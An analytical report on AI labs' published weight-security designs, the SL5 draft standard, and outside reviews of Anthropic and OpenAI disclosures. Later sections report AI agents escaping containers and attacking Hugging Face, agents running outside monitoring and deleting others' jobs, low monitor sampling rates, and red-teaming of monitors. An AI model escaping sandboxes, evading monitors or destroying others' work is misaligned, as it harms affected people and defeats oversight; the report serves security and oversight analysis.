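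The secure accelerator is the part of the draft most likely to have come from a lab. OpenAI proposed in 2024 giving each accelerator its own cryptographic identity, and the draft requires one. But RAND called for confidential computing the same year, and chip makers were already building it into their products. The draft's 30 references include RAND's report and many government documents, but none of the labs' security publications. The two references from lab leaders are about how soon AI might automate research.

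When the same control appears in a lab's design and in a standard, it may come from a source older than both. NIST's catalogue included dual authorisation in 2020, three years before Anthropic proposed two-party control. RAND recommended hardware limits on output the year before Anthropic announced its own limits. RAND may not have been the original source either, since it interviewed people from AI companies, who could have suggested measures their employers hadn't published.

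A citation would be better evidence of borrowing, as would a change to the draft soon after a lab published something. Unusual details would also be better evidence than common controls such as two-person rules, which are too widespread to indicate borrowing. If a lab had been first to describe removing a model's reasoning to save bandwidth, for example, finding that measure in the draft would strongly suggest borrowing.

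The labs probably influenced the standard more by sending staff to help write it than by publishing their designs. An engineer in a working group could explain which rules had failed in practice, and the group would have no public document to cite.

### Reuse of the 2025 inference design

The 2025 confidential inference paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic has a clearer record of reuse, because later authors cite it. *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), by the software company Red Hat, cites it for "mutual" attestation, in which the model's owner and the customer both check the TEE. The Red Hat publication describes exploratory work with Tinfoil, a confidential computing project whose chief executive also contributed to the SL5 draft.

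Red Hat introduces the citation with "As also defined", which suggests that it was noting agreement with the paper more than deriving its design from it. Its team made its own implementation choices, such as packaging the encrypted weights as a container image, the usual format for distributing cloud software. Red Hat cautions that the work isn't part of a supported product. The citation therefore shows that engineers outside the AI labs found the paper useful for explaining a design, but not that anyone uses that design to protect a frontier model.

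*OpenPcc* (2026), an academic paper that presents a prototype of the same name, uses the 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic design mainly for comparison. The researchers graded six existing systems on seven properties, using only public evidence. They gave the 2025 design full marks for separation of trust, meaning that the company running the service isn't also the one vouching for the hardware. They gave it no marks for reproducible builds or user anonymity, and objected that it came without an implementation others could deploy.

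They also gave the design no credit for remote attestation, although their text lists it among the designs that provide attestation. The design depends on attestation to release the key, so the grade is almost certainly a mistake, and it shows that even specialists who study a published design closely can misread it.

The researchers then built an open-source system with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. They tested it on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. Their additions to the security hardware delayed each request by less than 10% of its GPU processing time. The threat model concerns the theft of users' data, so the result doesn't show how well such a system would protect model weights. Still, publishing the earlier designs had a practical benefit, because the researchers identified the lack of working code as a gap in them and filled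 it.

### Other routes to a standard

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. The standard centers on when to release the key to encrypted weights. As Pogorelec describes it, a key broker does the job of the KMS in the 2025 inference design. The developer signs the conditions for release in advance and can withdraw access later.

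The standard comes with 91 automated tests at four levels, so its conditions are much more precise than the SL5 draft's. But the tests cover only the logic of the exchange. They use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so someone could pass all of them without owning any confidential hardware. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

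OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on a real H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. A buyer would need to repeat that test on the machines that will hold the weights. Even then, the broker couldn't detect forged attestations like those in the TEE.fail attack.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It publishes guidance, contributes to formal standards and runs a private channel where members share information about threats. Its executive director told a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that securing frontier AI "does not require starting from scratch" (full testimony in Meserole (2026), *The AI Security Landscape*). He pointed to familiar measures such as access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring.

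That advice works better against most attackers than against the one described in the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues also build on established practice, but they write that current AI chips fall short of SL5 and that private companies may not be able to vet their staff well enough.

NIST is developing its own overlays for AI, based on its view that the controls will "largely be similar" to those for any software (*Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2025). One of the project's five use cases is security for AI developers. As of 20 October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no overlay for developers. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

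In the outline it circulated for comment, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already meets the catalogue's moderate baseline, and asks whether that assumption is right. The SL5 draft assumes a much higher starting point. A company could therefore follow one NIST-based overlay for AI and still be far from meeting another, so a claim of "NIST alignment" means little unless the company names the overlay and the baseline.

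In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, another industry group, published the AI Controls Matrix, a checklist that companies can use to assess themselves or their suppliers. It covers many kinds of AI services, so it is less suited to a lab whose main worry is a foreign intelligence agency.

State law could give such documents more force. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The law also introduces annual audits, and auditors will need a way to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. A detailed public standard would be an obvious reference, even if it wasn't written for audits.

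### When companies help write the rules

Companies that help write a standard can steer it towards what they already do and leave the hard parts vague. Twelve companies have published their own safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that a handful of developers write their own safeguards with "virtually no oversight". It would have NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies set common hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, as the government already does for nuclear facilities. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, similarly argue that lab security is a national security responsibility and shouldn't be left to private business decisions.

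The SL5 Task Force wants rules that are secure but also workable for people who have to train models quickly. It defends the companies' involvement by saying it needs their engineers to find out what is workable. It has also invited outsiders to challenge the draft and published a list of its own doubts.

The draft's contents partly support this defence. A group that wanted to approve current practice would be unlikely to propose cutting off the internet, banning interactive coding near the weights and possibly ruling out training across several sites. The task force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), has also criticised OpenAI, a participant's employer. In a June 2026 review of OpenAI's proposals for regulating frontier AI, the institute found that OpenAI had worked out the parts that would override other laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and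 assessors on which the system would depend.

The companies' influence is easier to see in two decisions the draft leaves to them. A developer chooses which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, so it could comply by declaring that none are. Its own chief security officer or site manager also certifies that its buildings meet the rules. The task force questions whether such certification gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside body could take over both decisions without changing any of the technical controls.

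In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report that defined the level, argues that developers won't reach SL5 without the government. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind rivals if it alone spends heavily on security. Nevo therefore wants the government to build and own highly secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and to run them with private partners.

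He also proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, sometimes starting with an employee's login. A company that withstood such an attack would have much stronger evidence for its security than a certificate from its own staff. The public might see little of that evidence, though, because the agencies would probably classify the results.

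## How outside reviewers and security practitioners have judged the publications

Most outsiders can judge a developer's security only from what it publishes, so they misjudge it if they read carelessly. Five questions help a reader avoid mistaking a plan for a working control. The table lists the answers for ASL-3, the security standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025.

| Question | Answer for ASL-3 |
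|---|---|
| What kind of document is it? | A policy that sets the standard, and a report that describes the controls |
| Which attackers does it exclude? | States that target Anthropic, about ten groups with state-level resources, and insiders who can get access to systems that process weights |
| What does the company say it runs today? | Two-party control and a "preliminary" limit on outgoing data, among others |
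| What evidence does it offer? | A mention of outside audits, without their findings |
| What changed since the last version? | Anthropic excluded more insiders in the month it activated the standard |

The last answer comes from the policy's change log, which someone reading only the report on the controls could easily miss. Six months later, the change recorded there was central to a public argument about whether Anthropic was keeping its word.

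### Could a cloud company's staff reach the weights?

In November 2025 a critic argued on a public forum that Anthropic was violating its own security policy. The policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. Customers could use Claude through many ordinary Amazon and Google data centres, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host it too, so copies of the weights had to be on those companies' machines.

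The critic then imagined a senior executive at one of the three ordering a theft. Staff could open a server, or divert a copy of the model to another machine and alter the access logs. A competent team with unlimited physical access could read the decrypted weights from the server's memory. If so, a corporate espionage team could steal the weights, despite the policy's commitment to prevent such theft.

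The critic didn't think such a theft was likely. The critic roughly guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. One opponent replied that the theft would be a serious crime, and that getting caught would hurt a company far more than the theft could help it. The critic answered that companies do sometimes commit ruinous frauds, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and that Anthropic's policy made no exception for attackers who lacked a strong motive.

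The critic complained that Anthropic's policy described a level of protection the company didn't have, and that outsiders therefore couldn't rely on the policy to predict what Anthropic would do. The critic did not call the company reckless.

### Who counts as an insider?

Much of the argument depended on whom the policy counted as a "sophisticated" insider. The policy included "internal employees" among the attackers in scope but excluded sophisticated insiders, whom a footnote defined by their access to systems that process model weights. It never stated whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

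ASL-3 excludes insiders from the attackers it is meant to stop, but the term can be read in two ways. If insiders are only Anthropic's own employees, ASL-3 should stop an attack by a team at Amazon or Google. If they include anyone with access to the machines, the exclusion covers much of a cloud company's data-centre staff. One critic thought this broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100.

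The critic's reading fits the text better, because the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". The critic also asked Claude and Gemini, and both gave the same reading. Their answers are modest evidence of how an ordinary reader would understand the words, but they don't show how secure the servers are.

A senior member of Anthropic's security team wrote publicly that ASL-3 protections covered every place where Anthropic deployed its models, including cloud companies, but declined to discuss particular partners. According to the critic, the same person later said in a brief private reply that the May policy change dealt with the concern. These answers are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Anthropic defends against cloud staff and the second implies that it doesn't have to.

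A second Anthropic employee first wrote that the critic's scenario was out of scope, citing a US government definition of "insider" that seemed to support a broad reading. In later replies, the employee took "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves, which put technicians with physical access to the machines but no such authorisation back in scope. The employee believed Anthropic was well protected against these technicians, but didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' security. Even after asking colleagues, the employee wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights", and promised to push for clearer wording.

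In the critic's scenario, an executive orders the theft and technicians carry it out. Under that last reading, whether the theft is in scope may depend on whether the executive has authorised access. Anthropic's staff didn't say which people at its partners had such access.

Another participant objected to the exclusion because criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. The participant argued that a company can hardly claim strong protection against organised crime if it leaves out the employees with the most useful accounts. Two-party control partly answers this objection, because one stolen login isn't enough.

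### Did a defender mistake a design for a deployment?

One defender of Anthropic asked the critic to name a specific attack that the existing safeguards wouldn't stop. The defender understood that the weights ran inside a "fairly locked down trusted execution environment", which received its keys only when it needed them. That description closely resembles the confidential inference paper that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs, which is only a reference design.

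The defender wasn't relying on that paper, however. When the critic mentioned Anthropic's "whitepaper", the defender asked whether this meant the security policy. The defender had given no source for the claim about trusted execution environments, so the claim was an unsupported belief about what Anthropic ran rather than a misreading of the design.

The paper recommends measures that most data centres don't use, and the critic took this as a sign that Anthropic's partners didn't use them either. That suspicion is reasonable, but a company can publish a design before, during or after building it, so the paper isn't evidence either way about whether the partners had these protections.

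The defender also argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft presumably know how to control their own staff, because they run services for classified US government work. The critic replied that Claude seemed to run mostly in ordinary data centres, not classified ones. A third participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers and the outside audit that supported Amazon's claims about them. The critic thought such a system could still fail against someone who opened the machine. By October 2025, researchers had shown cheap physical attacks on some Intel and AMD servers. Their work makes the worry more credible, but they didn't test the servers that hold Claude's weights.

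The critic could raise this argument using public documents that showed which attackers Anthropic promised to stop and where customers could use Claude. The documents left out who held the decryption keys, whether the servers could resist physical tampering, and whether Anthropic could check its partners' access logs. The critic doubted that Anthropic had reliable logs of who approached the machines, but had no way to find out.

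Anthropic could have settled the question of wording by stating in one sentence whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders, which would have revealed almost nothing to a thief. An auditor would have been needed to check whether models in a partner's environment met the standard. The policy required Anthropic to document how they did, and an auditor could have read that documentation and published a verdict without the sensitive details.

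The same categories were still in use the following year. According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, ASL-3 covered corporate espionage but excluded sophisticated insiders.

### The list that Anthropic promised

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, another critic pointed out that the company had not published a promised list of its security measures. In the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic had outlined its planned ASL-3 security and said it would publish a fuller list of the measures it had implemented once RAND's report on protecting model weights was out. RAND published the report in May 2024.

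The revision also removed many specific measures from the standard. The 2023 version had called for searching the premises for signs of intrusion, using decoys to catch attackers, and limiting how many queries each set of credentials could make. The 2024 version focused on which attackers to stop and how to check that the defences worked. It kept some numbers, including an expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic had reported about 8% that May, so meeting this expectation required no increase.

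The critic first called the new standard too vague. Another participant argued that it was clearer than the old one about attackers and testing, two important matters. The critic then largely came to agree, accepting that a company may waste effort on the wrong measures if it commits to particular ones too early. But a flexible standard needs outside auditors, because readers can no longer check the company against a list of measures.

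Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 partly made up for the missing list. It described several of the main controls but did not name all of the more than one hundred it mentioned. The original complaint is therefore still fair, though less serious than in 2024.

A reader who saw only the revised policy wouldn't have known that Anthropic had ever made the promise, which is a good reason to compare versions. Another goal of the 2023 policy was "containment", which included stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, though the policy required little of this at ASL-3. The 2024 revision covered only security. By August 2026, Anthropic was again describing escape by its own models as a risk it had to guard against.

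### What the Future of Life Institute could grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares many more companies but reveals much less about how they protect their model weights. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven reviewers grade nine developers using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

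These scores aren't grades for weight security. The institute wrote that it couldn't assess what companies invest in protecting weights because companies rarely disclose it, so it looked at how they assess cybersecurity risks from their models. Of the index's 37 indicators, the closest to weight security is "risk treatment", which combines control of access to models with safeguards against misuse and several other matters. The reviewers graded it together with three other indicators about safety frameworks, so Anthropic's B- in that category could reflect good threat modelling or good governance as easily as good security.

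The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, so a company with attractive documents and weak enforcement could score well. It acknowledged that it often couldn't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, which means that a company with excellent but secret security could score badly. The institute's biographies of the reviewers describe experts in machine learning and AI governance, but no specialist in computer security.

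The index's clearest finding on security concerned Google DeepMind, which the reviewers credited with a "sound" match between its models' abilities and RAND's security levels:

| What the model can do | Security Google DeepMind recommends |
|---|---|
| Substantially help people cause severe harm with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ |
| Greatly speed up AI research | SL3 |
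| Automate AI research | SL4 |

This mapping shows which class of attacker Google DeepMind thinks each kind of model must withstand. But it is a plan that depends on future test results, so it doesn't show how secure the company is now. Google DeepMind also adopted only RAND's goals and principles, leaving out the lists of measures that would let an outsider check its compliance. And RAND's SL2, the starting point for the first row, isn't designed to stop insiders. The reviewers credited Google DeepMind with a clear method, which doesn't mean they found its protection strong.

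The reviewers were harsher about how long the companies' promises last. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if the risks grew too high. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined every company's framework. The pledges weren't about protecting model weights, but many security promises appear in the same kind of document, and companies can revise them just as easily.

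The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades don't reflect OpenAI's August account of isolating research workloads or Anthropic's August Risk Report.

### Reviewers who saw the withheld evidence

METR had access to more material than the institute did. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. With both versions, METR could judge whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind.

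In a review of Anthropic's Risk Report published on 20 October 2026, METR concluded that examples withheld from the public made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public version of the August 2026 Risk Report itself disclosed substantial gaps in the monitoring. Anthropic uses other Claude models to check its internal traffic for dangerous behaviour, but it checks some kinds of traffic far more often than others. ai.rud.is collected the figures:

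| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning from common agent software | Answer only | 100% |
| Answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Answer only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and answer | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and answer | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and answer | 0.02%, inconsistently |

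The practitioner considered these sampling rates the main finding about Anthropic's monitoring. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor picks requests at random, the chance that it checks at least one of 100 requests is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. The chance reaches 50% only after about 350 requests, and the monitor would still have to detect the problem in the requests it checked.

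Anthropic also disclosed that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but described them only in the unredacted report to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. The practitioner thought this was reasonable but left a notable gap for public readers. Earlier in the year, someone from METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. This testing is better evidence than a description of the system's design, although the public can't tell how serious the remaining weaknesses are.

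### Reactions to OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 posts

McKay, the journalist who covered OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research clusters, called the clusters "thoughtfully designed" and welcomed the post as a precedent for other companies. He also noted that it appeared a day after current and former employees of leading AI companies published a letter calling for stronger whistleblower protections. OpenAI had also recently lost the two leaders of its team for controlling highly capable AI. The company therefore had good reason to look open about safety, though the timing doesn't make its description less accurate.

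McKay's favorable summary stated OpenAI's claim about protecting weights more strongly than OpenAI had. OpenAI introduced its list of protections with "may include", but McKay wrote that OpenAI had implemented the controls and that they "include" multi-party approval and limits on outgoing traffic.

Many of the controls he praised were also ordinary practice for companies that use the cloud. The US government's 2022 guidance on Kubernetes already recommended narrow permissions and separated networks. OpenAI promised only "high-level details", but other labs could still learn from the post how the company had combined familiar tools and added special rules for weights. A security engineer, though, would have found less new in it than "rare glimpse" suggests.

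OpenAI's May 2024 proposal drew a more worried response. The Decoder reported its six measures, including that AI systems should be able to work offline. By contrast, *OpenAI Wants to TRACK GPUs*, Video Highlight's automated summary of a video, accuses OpenAI in its title of going too far. The speaker in the video feared that chips with their own cryptographic identities might need authorisation to run particular models, which could make it harder for small companies to enter the market. The summary doesn't show that the speaker worked in security, so this is better treated as public concern than as a practitioner's verdict.

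The concern that signed hardware would shut out small companies confuses locking a model to approved chips with locking chips to approved models. OpenAI proposed only the first. Approved chips alone could decrypt the locked model, but they could still run any other model, including one that anyone can download. Small companies would be shut out only if the chips refused to run unapproved models. The concern still has some basis, because a government or manufacturer could enforce such a restriction more easily once every chip could prove its identity. A developer proposing signed hardware could answer much of the objection by stating who issues the identities and promising that the chips will run unsigned models.

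OpenAI's March 2025 post, *Security on the path to AGI*, received a brief recommendation on Dailydave, a security mailing list. Aitel (2025), in *OpenAI Security Research*, called it "worth reading" and added a smiley, but gave no reasons and did not say whether the controls were any good.

### Reactions to OpenAI's 2026 accounts

OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference about the Hugging Face incident, in which its models attacked another company's systems by accident. The security newsletter tl;dr sec featured the talk as a "deep dive" in its issue *Hugging Face Incident Black Hat Talk, CSS Bomb in your Inbox*. Clint Gibler, who writes the newsletter, has covered many companies since it began, and he has announced there that he is joining OpenAI. He promised to keep including good work from Anthropic, but his new job is still a reason for caution when he recommends something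 OpenAI has published.

A container specialist was more critical. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "containers don't contain" because of kernel flaws. The specialist was more surprised that AI agents are already good at finding several small flaws and combining them into an escape route than that such routes exist.

The specialist also warned that user namespaces, a common remedy, could add risk. This Linux feature lets a program act as an administrator inside its container without having those powers over the whole machine. But it can also give the program access to more of the operating system's code, and therefore to more possible flaws. A published design that lists "user namespaces" as a protection would need to explain how the company limits this added risk.

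These comments relied on a timeline that the writer Simon Willison had reconstructed from a video of OpenAI's talk. The specialist's technical judgement was independent, but the facts came from OpenAI, so the later commentary would probably have missed anything the company left out of its talk.

A talk by an OpenAI engineer suggests that the June 2024 account is dated. OpenAI had named gVisor in 2024 as its extra protection for riskier tasks. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Abhishek Bhardwaj said that microVMs, which are very small virtual machines, were clearly better for isolating agents than containers or gVisor, The Stack reported. He was describing principles for a system that runs agents' code, so his talk doesn't prove that OpenAI has removed gVisor from its research clusters. But another lab that copied the 2024 design should at least reconsider using gVisor.

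The Stack criticized OpenAI for paying too little attention to a vulnerable connection across its security boundary while some of its engineers were strengthening the sandbox. The reporter thought the people testing an unreleased model had been in too much of a hurry. A developer can describe its sandbox accurately and still give readers a false sense of safety if it doesn't mention the services the sandbox is allowed to reach.

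Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged that the incident showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world ability to hack, and wrote that the company was strengthening its safety requirements as a result. His explanation of what changed is useful because it identifies both the old assumption and the new work. He was less clear about which controls are in place today. He described "investing significantly" in basic controls, which could mean that OpenAI had finished them or had only begun.

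### Reactions to Anthropic's 2026 accounts

A practitioner writing at ai.rud.is respected Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report more for its admissions than for its conclusions, and found the overall risk ratings the least interesting part. The practitioner valued the specific claims that later evidence could prove false, and praised Anthropic for stating plainly that its protection of model weights didn't extend to targeted theft by states.

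The practitioner thought the best parts were the accounts of things that had gone wrong. One described how AI agents ran outside Anthropic's monitoring and deleted other people's jobs on a sensitive cluster. The practitioner concluded from this case that Anthropic had designed its monitoring thoughtfully but had relied too heavily on assumptions about what the monitoring covered. The blogger thezvi also gave the case its own section in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

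Another incident account, in the August report, adds to press reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April. Journalists had described outsiders who guessed the model's web address with help from someone at a contractor. The report describes contractors at data-labelling companies who exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model. This is probably the same incident, and if so, the key explains how the guess could have worked. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks, and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

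Ninety minutes is a fast response, but two weeks is a long time for a company not to notice outsiders using its most closely guarded model. The response time alone would have made Anthropic's security look much better. Publishing both figures lets readers see that detection was weaker than response.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, compared Anthropic and OpenAI more directly. It puts the leading companies at roughly RAND's SL3, but provides no test or inspection to support that estimate. It also sorts some of Anthropic's published controls by level, classifying the rule that allows only approved programs on staff devices as an SL4 measure and the limit on outgoing data only as progress towards SL4.

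The essay found some evidence that OpenAI was taking similar steps, but OpenAI had published less detail. OpenAI's August account later narrowed that difference for research workloads. The essay cited Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap both as an example of good practice and as evidence that "lays bare the gap" between the company's present security and its goals for the next year. Any developer deciding how much to disclose faces the problem that publishing a roadmap also gives critics more to quote.

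The essay credits OpenAI for stating in its Preparedness Framework that models at or near the highest level of danger need extra security during development, even if the company never plans to release them. But the essay also notes that OpenAI doesn't specify what the extra security would be, and that some internal models, such as research copies with their safeguards removed and models deliberately trained to misbehave, might never undergo the tests that would trigger it.

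The essay therefore calls for each developer to keep an inventory of its internal models, including altered copies, and use an automated process to decide which need closer testing. Models that posed more risk than the company's best public model would by default get protection strong enough to stop leading state-backed attackers. The company would publish dates for reaching that level of protection and report its progress. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report already contained such an inventory, but it grouped altered copies under the original model's name, so readers couldn't tell how many dangerous variants existed or whether any had extra protection.
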